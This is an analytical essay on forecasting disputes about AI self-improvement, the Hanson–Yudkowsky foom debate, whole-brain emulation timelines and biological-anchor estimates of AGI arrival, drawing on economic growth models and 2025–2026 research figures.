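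More recent figures are also ambiguous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed in the main training phase to match GPT-2's performance fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. The computation that developers put into training has grown faster, at four- to fivefold a year, which favours Hanson. But one estimate covering every stage of development puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year, which would favour Yudkowsky. Neither figure supports his suggestion that a mind of human ability could run on a desktop computer from 2008.

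### The exchange over AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed a success for his own side. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, had become superhuman at Go after three days of playing against itself on four specialised chips. Yudkowsky stressed that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. Its architecture was simpler than its predecessor's, and a single laboratory had built it without buying specialised parts from a wider market. As he understood it, Hanson's view implied that human knowledge and a market of suppliers would hold back such gains.

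Yudkowsky also noted that Go programs had gone from never beating a professional to being far better than any human in about two years, without any self-improvement. He admitted that he would not have predicted this and would have lost money betting against it. He still counted it in his favour, because he thought reality was even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

Hanson replied that the dispute had always been about whether one small system could outdo the rest of the world across tasks as varied as the whole economy. Computer scientists had long had simple, general tools that were superhuman at narrow jobs, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. In his experience, the main difficulty with most real software was managing the complexity of combining many simple tools, and he did not think one last tool would change that.

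Hanson's reply is convincing about Go, which has fixed rules and a clear winner and allows unlimited practice. The 2023 retrospective added that DeepMind's later program for StarCraft II, a game with hidden information and far more complex rules, first had to learn from human games. But Hanson also said the most important evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest systems turned out to be. Language models are now the broadest systems anyone has built, and their architecture is fairly simple, so on that test the evidence has moved towards Yudkowsky since 2017. Hanson can answer that the complexity is in the weights, which training fills with content from human writing.

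By 2021 Yudkowsky had also conceded that deep learning had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than he had argued to Hanson, and that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity it took. He could now imagine AI reaching or passing human level in interesting ways just by using more computing power, and perhaps staying there for a while before any foom. He again said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than his own was. That is fair on speed and generality, but the gains came from running methods on ever more hardware, which was Hanson's account of how AI succeeds, and this makes a takeoff in a small project harder to imagine.

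Yudkowsky's memory of the debate is also not always reliable. He later recalled having argued that people design cars without having a special brain region for it, an argument that would have anticipated general systems such as GPT-3. The retrospective reports that a search of the collected debate for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not find this argument.

### When self-improvement accelerates

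Economists can state the central question more exactly. Let *A* be the level of AI software, measured by how little computation it needs to reach a given ability, and let *L* be the amount of research labour. In a standard model of innovation, the growth rate of *A* is

*L*^λ · *A*^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how much additional researchers speed up progress, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. If the number of researchers is fixed and β is positive, growth slows as the software improves. Suppose instead that AI does the research, and that doubling the software's efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. *L* then rises in proportion to *A*, the growth rate becomes *A*^(λ−β), and growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β.

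Even if λ exceeds β, the acceleration may be much slower than foom. Suppose that software triples every year at first, so that it doubles in about seven and a half months. If λ exceeds β by 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and doublings take only a week once the software is 32 times as good. If λ exceeds β by only 0.2, doublings don't get that short until the software is about 33 million times as good, and researchers may run out of possible improvements long before then. Yudkowsky's "weeks or hours" therefore requires λ > β and either a large enough gap between them or a great deal of room for the software to improve.

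In traditional industries, β is large enough that steady progress has required more and more research. Cunningham and colleagues write that studies of software, including AI, also find that progress doesn't sustain its own acceleration unless AI adds to the research effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues from empirical evidence that if AI did the research, the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

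Cunningham and colleagues estimate λ/β from growth rates. When progress is steady, *L*^λ · *A*^(−β) stays constant, so λ/β equals the growth rate of the software divided by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the ratio about 1. That would put AI on the border between acceleration and slowdown if AI labour rose in proportion to *A*.

So far it has not, because people still do much of the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trace the feedback in steps, from better algorithms to more capable AI to more research. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers exceeds 1. The first is λ/β, the second is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and the third is the number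 of points gained per unit increase in the logarithm of *A*. They estimate the third at about 6.5. If λ/β is 1, each point must therefore raise research effort by more than about 15% for the acceleration to sustain itself.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely too high. The staff were also describing their work around the release of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold figure does not correspond exactly to the 16-point difference.

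At 9% a point, the product of the three numbers is a little under 0.6. This product corresponds to *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a uranium pile. Each improvement leads to further improvements a little over half its size, and the whole series adds up to somewhat more than twice the original improvement. AI could therefore eventually make software progress about twice as fast even if the process is not self-sustaining. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in the autumn of 2026 does not by itself show that the process has become self-sustaining.

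Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion using his own ratio of the strength of the feedback to the rate at which research gets harder. Progress can be rapid while this ratio is below 1, and the ratio can pass 1 before anyone sees an acceleration, so watching the pace of progress is a poor substitute for measuring the feedback.

The gap between the estimated gain of 9% and the threshold of 15% is also uncertain. If software improved tenfold a year while research effort tripled, λ/β would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated gain. If software improved 2.5-fold a year, the threshold would be about 18%. The 9% is also an average over 16 points, and the recent gain may be higher. If the first ten points made researchers 1.5 times as productive and the last six raised the total to four times, the recent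 gain would be about 18% a point, above the 15% threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say that the gain has probably been increasing, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Two of them, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026).

### How scarce computing power could stop it

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, as human researchers do. If labour can substitute for computing power, more AI researchers can make up for fewer experiments. If the two are complements, each is of limited use without the other. Suppose research effort is the harmonic mean of labour *L* and experimental computing power *E*, or 2/(1/*L* + 1/*E*). If both start at 1 and only labour grows, research effort less than doubles, even with a million times as many AI researchers.

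Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether labour and computing power are substitutes or complements in AI research. Their basic model implied that they were substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, the same data implied that they were complements. The data therefore don't settle whether a shortage of computing power, possibly the most important limit on a takeoff based on software alone, would hold one back.

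Training could also impose a limit. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs more than small ones. In the extreme case, an AI that invented much better algorithms would gain little from them until it had more hardware. But researchers may have found such algorithms only because they were planning for larger machines, in which case an AI short of hardware might look for different ones.

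Human labour may also remain a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes software that does more research on the same computers from software that takes over tasks that only people could do before. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so speeding up the automated ones helps less and less while people still have to do the rest. It does not account for shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

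AI might also get much better only at work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that uses a chip at 50% efficiency, which can be improved at most twofold. They suggest that AI could speed up such optimisation, and even the algorithms as a whole, without equally speeding up progress in the broad abilities that the economy needs. There might then be an explosion within AI research that hardly appeared elsewhere.

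### What AI companies report

AI companies published several figures in 2026 on how much of their research AI does. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company previewed its coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that each engineer was merging about eight times as many lines of code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, because AI can make code so easy to produce that people write more than they need. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain, half the increase in lines merged, and technical workers in a METR survey reported a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times.

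Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares AI and human choices about what to do next in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview's choices beat the human ones 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. This improvement matters because people often say that judgment about what to try is the skill AI lacks. But Anthropic tested its own models, and winning single decisions is easier than running a whole project.

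OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share cannot exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI closely, described an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Both figures measure inputs to research. They suggest OpenAI finds AI labour worth paying for, but they do not show how much faster its models are improving.

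None of these figures can be used directly in the growth condition, which requires a measure of how much extra research effort each gain in capability brings. The companies also do not publish how they divide spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. An announcement of "recursive self-improvement" would not help much either, because people use the term differently. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill found that some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research, some for growth faster than exponential and some for full automation.

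### How each side can read the results

Yudkowsky can say that the feedback he described now exists, has grown stronger and may be close to its threshold. His theory allowed for years of steady progress below that point, so the estimate of 9% does not count heavily against him. He can also point out that acceleration makes leads larger, so companies that now look evenly matched could soon be far apart. While software becomes twice as good every eight months, a company two months ahead of its rivals has software about 19% better than theirs. If software became twice as good every two weeks, the same two-month lead would make the company's software about twenty times better.

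Hanson can say that the feedback runs through large companies that buy chips from others, sell to customers worldwide and stay close to one another in ability. Much of their growth depends on revenue and investment paying for more computing power, which is how he expected a whole economy to accelerate together. The growth condition also does not test his main claim, that no single AI would take over, because its single *A* could stand for one company's software or the whole industry's. If the product of the three numbers passed 1 at several companies at once, Yudkowsky would be right about speed, but Hanson could still be right about that claim.

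Some results would be much harder for either man to explain away. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann would clearly be able to take off, and that one near that level very probably could if it had access to its own code. If several such systems worked on AI for years, with plenty of computing power and nobody holding them back, and progress stayed gradual, his central claim would be wrong. That claim would also be in serious doubt if AI did all the research labour and the product of the three numbers still stayed well below 1. Hanson could not reconcile his view with a local explosion of the kind he rejected in 2014. It would also count against his view if one company's lead kept growing for years while well-funded rivals had similar chips and could study its products.

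## Why forecasts of whole-brain emulation are hard to test

Forecasts of whole-brain emulation are hard to test because forecasters disagree mostly about the part of the task where progress is hardest to measure. Progress on some other parts is now easy to measure, and emulation looks easier to forecast than AI because its goal is more definite. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), argued that researchers could probably achieve emulation by extending existing technology, whereas nobody had a clear measure of how far AI was from success.

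### The three parts of the task

The roadmap divides the task into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a working model, and running the model. To scan a brain, researchers would preserve it chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice. To translate the scan, they would trace each neuron through the images, find its synapses (the junctions where neurons signal to one another) and work out how each neuron and synapse behaves. Running the model would take a very large computer. It would also take a simulated body and surroundings, but according to the roadmap these would need only a fraction of the computing power.

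To emulate a brain, Sandberg and Bostrom thought, researchers would need a full list of its parts and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. This works only if the brain has a level of detail below which the finer workings don't matter. Computers have such a level, so a program can imitate an old computer by reproducing its logic operations without modelling the currents in its circuits. Turbulent fluids do not have one, and if brains don't either, emulation may be impossible.

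The date depends heavily on which level is enough. For each level, the roadmap estimated how many operations per second it would take to emulate a human brain in real time, and when $1 million would buy that much computing power. The table gives two dates because computing power per dollar was growing tenfold every 6.4 years for ordinary computers and every 3.7 years for supercomputers.

| What the model represents | Operations per second | Ordinary-computer trend | Supercomputer trend |
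|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Each neuron's electrical pulses | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| The same, plus small molecules | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| The same, plus proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants thought the right level was in the second, third or fourth row. The dates in those three rows alone range from 2019 to 2087. With a budget of $1 billion, the dates are 11 years earlier on the supercomputer trend and 19 years earlier on the other trend.

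The first of those dates has proved too early. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that simulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take about 20,000 graphics chips. Each chip would have to cost $50 for the total to be $1 million.

Nobody has established the right level since 2008. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists. About 70% agreed that the brain keeps long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of its connections, but there was no clear consensus on which features or scales are critical. Some people doubt that any ordinary computer would be enough, and if they are right, none of the dates in the table matters. According to *Biostasis*, a review of research on preserving people for possible revival, they think the parts of an emulation must physically interact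 as the parts of a brain do, which might require special hardware.

### The forecasts and the reasons for them

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, turned the roadmap into a probabilistic forecast by simulating 100,000 possible futures. For each run, the model picks a level of detail, a budget between $1 million and $1 billion, and a future path for computer prices, which together determine when the hardware is ready. It then picks a year within the next three decades for large-scale research to begin. Scanning takes about ten years from that point, give or take ten, and the time needed for the neuroscience is much more uncertain. Emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready. Among the runs where it arrives at all, the median date is 2064, and the middle half of the dates fall between 2053 and 2080.

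These dates are sensitive to the price data and the curve fitted to them. Using a different set of historical computer prices moves the median to 2059, and fitting a plain exponential curve moves it to 2115. In the main version, hardware arrives last in 56% of runs and neuroscience in 35%. With the other price data, the figures are 32% and 51%, so even the most likely bottleneck is uncertain. Sandberg described the model as in many ways just a combination of his own guesses, but said it lets other people see what follows from different guesses.

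In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson mainly objected that an early version assumed computing would soon reach a minimum cost and never get cheaper. Sandberg later added the exponential curve, which has no such floor. It still gives the latest date of the three because it follows the slow long-run trend in prices rather than the faster improvement after 2000.

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) takes cheap emulation as its premise and works out what kind of economy and society would follow. Most of its predictions don't depend on whether emulations arrive in 2050 or 2150. If another kind of human-level AI comes first, the premise fails and nobody will be able to test them.

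The most detailed recent forecast comes from Max Schons, a physician who led a year-long review of the field. He expects a well-validated emulation of a fruit fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that succeeds, he expects a mouse in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He allows ten more years for the mouse and 20 to 50 more for the human, which extends the human forecast to the late 2090s. Schons found the idea absurd in 2023, when a report for the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and that correcting the computer's tracing of neurons by hand would cost $7–21 billion. He now thinks $100 million and about five years might be enough to map one, because software has improved and there are new ways of labelling neurons.

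Sceptics can accept that progress and still expect emulation to take much longer, because a brain changes as it learns. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo written with help from an AI model, calls the rules for these changes the critical uncertainty. Researchers would like to watch individual synapses over days, but the only methods that show them in enough detail across a brain destroy the tissue, so each brain yields a single snapshot. Most existing models therefore keep their synapses fixed. The memo argues that such a model might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. Drugs, hormones and sleep also affect learning through chemistry that the usual models leave out.

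Past projects offer little help in estimating how long whole-brain emulation will take. Sandberg pointed out that nobody can tell which projects are comparable until they know what kind of problem emulation is, and by then the comparison is too late to be useful. Forecasters can at least compare brain scanning with other efforts to scale up a measurement, such as the Human Genome Project.

### What researchers have achieved

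The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers published a map of their connections, called a connectome, in 1986. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reports that researchers have now mapped the connectomes of about ten individual worms. Models of the worm can crawl and respond to simple stimuli, but forty years after the first map, none is generally accepted as an emulation.

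One reason no one has emulated the worm is that the connectome leaves out a lot. In one experiment, researchers switched on neurons in the worm's head with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the connectome, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside the synapses. Researchers have also never recorded more than about half of the worm's neurons at once. Schons attributes this partly to the worm bending and swinging its head too fast for the tracking software. The lack of a worm emulation is therefore evidence that neuron models are hard to get right, but weaker evidence than it first seems, because modellers have never had the recordings they need.

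Scanning has advanced much faster. In 2024, researchers published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. A group at Berkeley used it to build a model that responded to simulated sugar much as a real fly's brain does, though most of the model's neurons stayed silent and it could not learn. In 2025, researchers published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, 0.2% of the mouse's brain, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have checked only a small fraction of those neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the first worm mapped to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish.

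Hardware has also improved. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics chips. They simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120 of normal speed. But they had to guess most of the wiring from a scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses. The result shows that a machine can handle that many simple neurons, but it is almost no evidence of whether such neurons could reproduce a human mind.

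Expectations about what will limit emulation have changed too. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom thought a lack of computing power or of money for large scanning facilities was most likely to hold it back. Zanichelli and colleagues call the lack of data for setting the models' parameters a more fundamental limit than hardware. There are decades of data on computer prices, but nobody knows how much biological data a faithful model needs.

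### Two forecasters and three dates

Suppose that Clare and Dan both expect researchers to be able to scan a human brain by 2045 and to have enough computing power by 2030. Clare expects adequate neuron models by 2040, and Dan expects them by 2120. Emulation needs all three, so the finish date is the latest of the three:

Clare: max(2045, 2030, 2040) = 2045

Dan: max(2045, 2030, 2120) = 2120

Suppose Clare and Dan both expect the computers needed for whole-brain emulation to be ready in 2030 and the first complete human scan to come in 2045. Clare expects emulation to be achieved as soon as the scan is done, while Dan thinks other obstacles will delay it until 2120. Their forecasts differ by 75 years, but every scanning or hardware milestone fits both equally well. If both milestones arrive on time, the Bayes factor between the forecasts is 1, meaning the evidence favors neither. A delay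 in scanning to 2060 wouldn't favor either forecast, because both would have been wrong about scanning by 15 years. Clare would move her date for emulation to 2060, and Dan would keep his at 2120.

Only evidence about the neuron models can favor one forecast over the other. Clare's date of 2040 might pass without a clear answer, because nobody can run a model of a whole human brain until there is a scan to build it from, and both forecasters expect that scan in 2045. Until then, researchers can test neuron models only on animals and small pieces of human tissue.

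Emulating a fruit fly would be a better early test than any number of scans. If Clare gives a 70% chance to a validated fly emulation by 2034, the end of Schons's range, and Dan gives it 20%, success would favour Clare by a factor of 3.5, and failure would favour Dan by 80/30, or about 2.7. Either result would be useful evidence, but Dan could reasonably say that human neurons are more complicated than a fly's, or that a model that behaves correctly for a minute may still be unable to store memories for decades.

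A long period without visible progress would not prove Dan right. Sandberg noted that if neuroscience is the last part to arrive, the breakthrough could come suddenly, after most people have stopped paying attention to the field. By then, computers would be much more powerful than an emulation needs, so many emulations could follow almost at once. If hardware is the last part to arrive, people should get more warning, because emulations of smaller animals would come first.

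Clare and Dan each gave single dates. Forecasters who give probabilities instead can easily combine them wrongly. Someone who gives each part an even chance of being ready by 2050 might conclude the same for emulation as a whole. If the three parts are independent, the chance is only 0.5³, or 12.5%. It could be as high as 50% if the same causes, such as a surge of funding, would speed up or delay all three. A forecaster who publishes only the final date therefore hides which part is in dispute and how they assumed the parts were linked.

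### No accepted test of success

On 8 March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have passed the first big milestone. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026), Eon's chief executive, announced that the company had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg listed four ingredients: the connectome, connection strengths based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and a very simple neuron model. The list has no rule for learning. Schons thinks any viable emulation must include changes in the wiring due to activity, as well as hormones and some cells other than neurons, so Eon's model does not meet his standard.

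Critics asked how the brain model controlled the body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objected that the model seemed to lack a counterpart to the spinal cord, which carries commands from the brain to the muscles. Eon then explained that it had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body. This made some neuroscientists angrier, and some accused the company of gross misrepresentation. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quoted Kenneth Hayworth, president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and an adviser to Eon, who said he had told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Hanson, another adviser, reposted the comment.

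*The digital sphinx* describes a deliberately absurd combination, a model of a worm's brain controlling a fly's body. After training by trial and error, the combination imitated a fly's behaviour well. Fly-like behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the model producing it works like a fly's brain.

Looking inside the model is therefore essential, but people disagree about what to look for. Zanichelli and colleagues define an emulation as a model that produces the right outputs by the same internal causes as the brain, "at a chosen level of biophysical detail". Researchers who choose different levels can disagree about whether a program is an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues also propose a minimum standard, but meeting it would not show that a model is accurate, and they acknowledge that the field has no standard way to evaluate emulations. Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation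 research, responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed definitions and measures of success.

Some possible tests are fairly specific. *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* asked whether Eon's model showed the pattern of activity that real flies use to track which way they are facing. Researchers could also switch particular neurons on or off in the model and in living flies, then compare the effects. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom suggested training an animal before scanning it and checking whether the emulation remembers what the animal learned. Such a memory would be much harder to fake than walking or grooming, provided nobody trained the model on the same task.

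For humans, it also matters whether the emulation copies a particular person. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not have any one person's memories or personality. Sandberg and Bostrom list such a "species generic" emulation as one level of success and the emulation of an individual as a higher one. Hanson's ems are copies of particular people with particular skills. Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is for a generic emulation, so a forecaster could agree with it and still expect ems a century later.

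### Whether AI comes first

AGI could change the date of emulation more than any discovery about neurons. Forecasts made in 2026 put AGI anywhere from the next few years to the middle of the century, and most of that range is earlier than when Schons expects human emulation. The 2026 memo predicts that AGI will probably arrive within five to ten years and that emulation is unlikely to come first.

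Schons doubts that AI will speed up all of the work, because much of it consists of handling tissue, which can go no faster than the chemistry allows. Even allowing for these limits, the memo estimates that with superintelligent AI and about $10 billion of equipment, a human emulation might follow within six months if everything went right, and more realistically in over a year. Scanning one brain in a year would take roughly 16,000 microscopes. Researchers would also need to work out the learning rules and test the whole process on mice first, because a human brain scanned with the wrong method would be lost. These estimates are rough, and nobody has tried any of the steps at that scale. People who agree about the physical obstacles can still expect emulation to take decades or only a year or two, depending on what they assume about AI.

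This makes a date for emulation hard to interpret. Dan's 2120 might be his estimate for human researchers working alone. If AGI arrived in 2035 and produced an emulation in 2037, his forecast would score badly, even though he might have been right about how long people would have needed. Clare's would score much better, though she may have understood the neuroscience no better than he did. Asking both for a date assuming AGI does not come first would separate their views on the difficulty of emulation from their views on when AGI will arrive, but nobody could score the answers if AGI did come first.

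AI could also remove the commercial reason to build an emulation. The memo estimates that running one human brain in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 H100 AI chips. If AI systems could do the same work on far fewer chips, employers would have little use for ems, and the project would depend on people who wanted emulation for science or for their own survival. A question about when the first human emulation will run might then stay open for decades after emulation became possible.

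## Why the same evidence leaves informed people apart

Clare and Dan, the two forecasters of brain emulation, could identify which part of the task they disagreed about. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a more basic disagreement about which past events were relevant to their question. A forecaster who takes the outside view has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases to predict from, and two people who know the same history can choose different ones.

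### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000) used the whole history of the world economy as his reference class. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he took estimates of world output going back two million years and found that three modes of growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry, fit them well. Output doubled at regular intervals within each mode, and each new mode grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

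In *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, Hanson wrote that the industrial economy had doubled about every 15 years over the last century, some 60 times as fast as the farming economy. The farming economy therefore took about 900 years to double. If farming grew a hundred times as fast as foraging, the foraging economy took around 90,000 years. Hanson also thought that the change to industry was still under way, and that the economy would eventually settle into doubling about every six years, 150 times as fast as under farming.

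Another jump of the same size would make the economy double every three months (15 years divided by 60) or about every two weeks (six years divided by 150). Hanson's own estimates have varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998) gave a range of one month to four years, while the 2000 paper suggested days. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expected the economy to be doubling every month or faster within a century or so, after a transition of no more than five years.

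This forecast is based on two earlier jumps. *A note on historical economic growth*, from Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, quotes Hanson's conclusion along with its two conditions, that one takes the model of separate modes seriously and that the next transition resembles the earlier ones. Hanson himself calls the data on the foraging and early farming eras "pretty poor".

Other people see continuous acceleration in the same history, with no separate growth modes to count. *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years or more, which fits a steady industrial mode better than continued acceleration. But estimates for the ancient world could easily be wrong by a factor of two, enough to change the shape of the early curve. One participant in the discussion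 of *Does economic history point toward a singularity* thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to an informal argument.

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach because two things that look alike on a graph can have different causes, and the resemblance then gives no reason to expect them to behave alike. His clearest example was Ray Kurzweil's forecast that computers would match the human brain in the 2020s and then keep improving at the same rate for decades. Yudkowsky argued that human researchers had produced that trend, so it should not continue unchanged once much faster minds were doing the research. The same argument applies to foraging, farming and industry, which all depended on human brains of roughly the same design.

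Hanson answered with his rule against trusting untested concepts. He could add that farming and industry were also new causes of growth, and that his reference class consists of such breaks. Yudkowsky could reply that neither farming nor industry changed the brain. The objection shows that a trend can break when its cause changes, but not how large the break will be, and Yudkowsky offered no numbers to replace Hanson's.

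### Biological anchors

A second dispute over reference classes began in 2020, when Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy wrote a report forecasting the arrival of "transformative" AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. According to *Biological Anchors*, a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she estimated a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

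Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then asked when somebody could afford it. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. Nobody knows which amount to count, so she used six "anchors" and weighted them. One was all the computation a brain performs while growing up, and another was all the computation animal brains have performed since the first neurons. Three more started from the brain's processing power and differed in how long the AI would have to act before it learned whether it had done well. The last based the AI model's size on that of the human genome.

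The table gives her median requirement for each anchor, in arithmetic operations, assuming 2020 algorithms. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of that year, took about 10^23 operations. The last two columns show when training runs would reach each requirement if effective computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) grew 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold every year.

| Anchor | Operations needed | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
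|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10^28 | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10^31 | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10^34 | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10^38 | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 2052 | 2037 |

The calculation behind these dates is simpler than Cotra's, which allowed growth to slow. It still shows that the yearly growth rate can matter as much as the choice of anchor.

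Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, rejected the method in a series of imaginary conversations with forecasters. He began with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had predicted strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's computing power. Supercomputers reached that level on schedule, but strong AI did not follow. Yudkowsky argued that the date depends on three things, of which forecasters can extrapolate only the first: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power it takes to build one at each level of knowledge.

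Yudkowsky also argued that a base rate has to come from something "sufficiently similar". The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI would arrive in the year computers could first draw 20 watts. He thought comparing computation was just as bad, since evolution and human engineers use it in completely different ways. He expected the estimates to be too high, because researchers would keep finding methods that needed less computation.

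In one argument, Yudkowsky disputed Cotra's assumption that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given task every two to three years. If that were right, he said, researchers should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, using only 2017 methods and about twice the computing power. He found this implausible.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress turned out to be the largest error. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander reports a comparison of her forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. She had come close on spending and on the price of computing, but algorithms had improved about threefold a year, where she had expected about 30%. Effective computing power therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. For algorithms, Cotra had relied mainly on the 44-fold figure for AlexNet, then assumed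 slower progress for transformative AI. She had said that she had researched this part least. Putting the newer figures into a later version of the model moves its date for AGI from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concludes that most of the method held up. He sees no sign yet of the new paradigm that Yudkowsky expected to make the calculation irrelevant, though he accepts that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI well before 2050. In 2024, developers began letting models compute for longer before answering, but he considers that change too small to count as a new paradigm. Others might count it, because Yudkowsky never said how large the change would have to be.

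Yudkowsky thinks his critique was clearly correct in retrospect. In December 2025, he asked readers of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* whether it was unfair to say that Open Philanthropy had let bad timelines guide its funding. A commenter who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy replied that it "looks great in retrospect" and had taken seriously the chance of AGI within two decades when almost nobody else did. The commenter considered anchors a bad way to forecast AGI, but better than all the others.

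Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, recalled going through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changing the numbers he disagreed with, and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people did not admit that intuition came first if the same method could give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo said that working with the model had changed his intuitions. Sharing a model did not make its users agree, but they could see which numbers they disagreed about, and later data could correct one of those numbers. The corrected date of 2030 is still weak support for the anchors themselves, because people chose the correction after seeing how fast AI had improved.

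Cotra revised her own forecast in 2022. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gave a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60% by 2050. In March 2026, by then working at METR, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software engineering forecasts she had made that January already felt much too conservative.

### Two colleagues with the same data

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett both worked at Epoch AI when they recorded its podcast *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, released in March 2025. They had the same data on computing power and test scores, but Barnett expected AI to push economic growth above 5% a year in about 10 to 15 years, while Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more.

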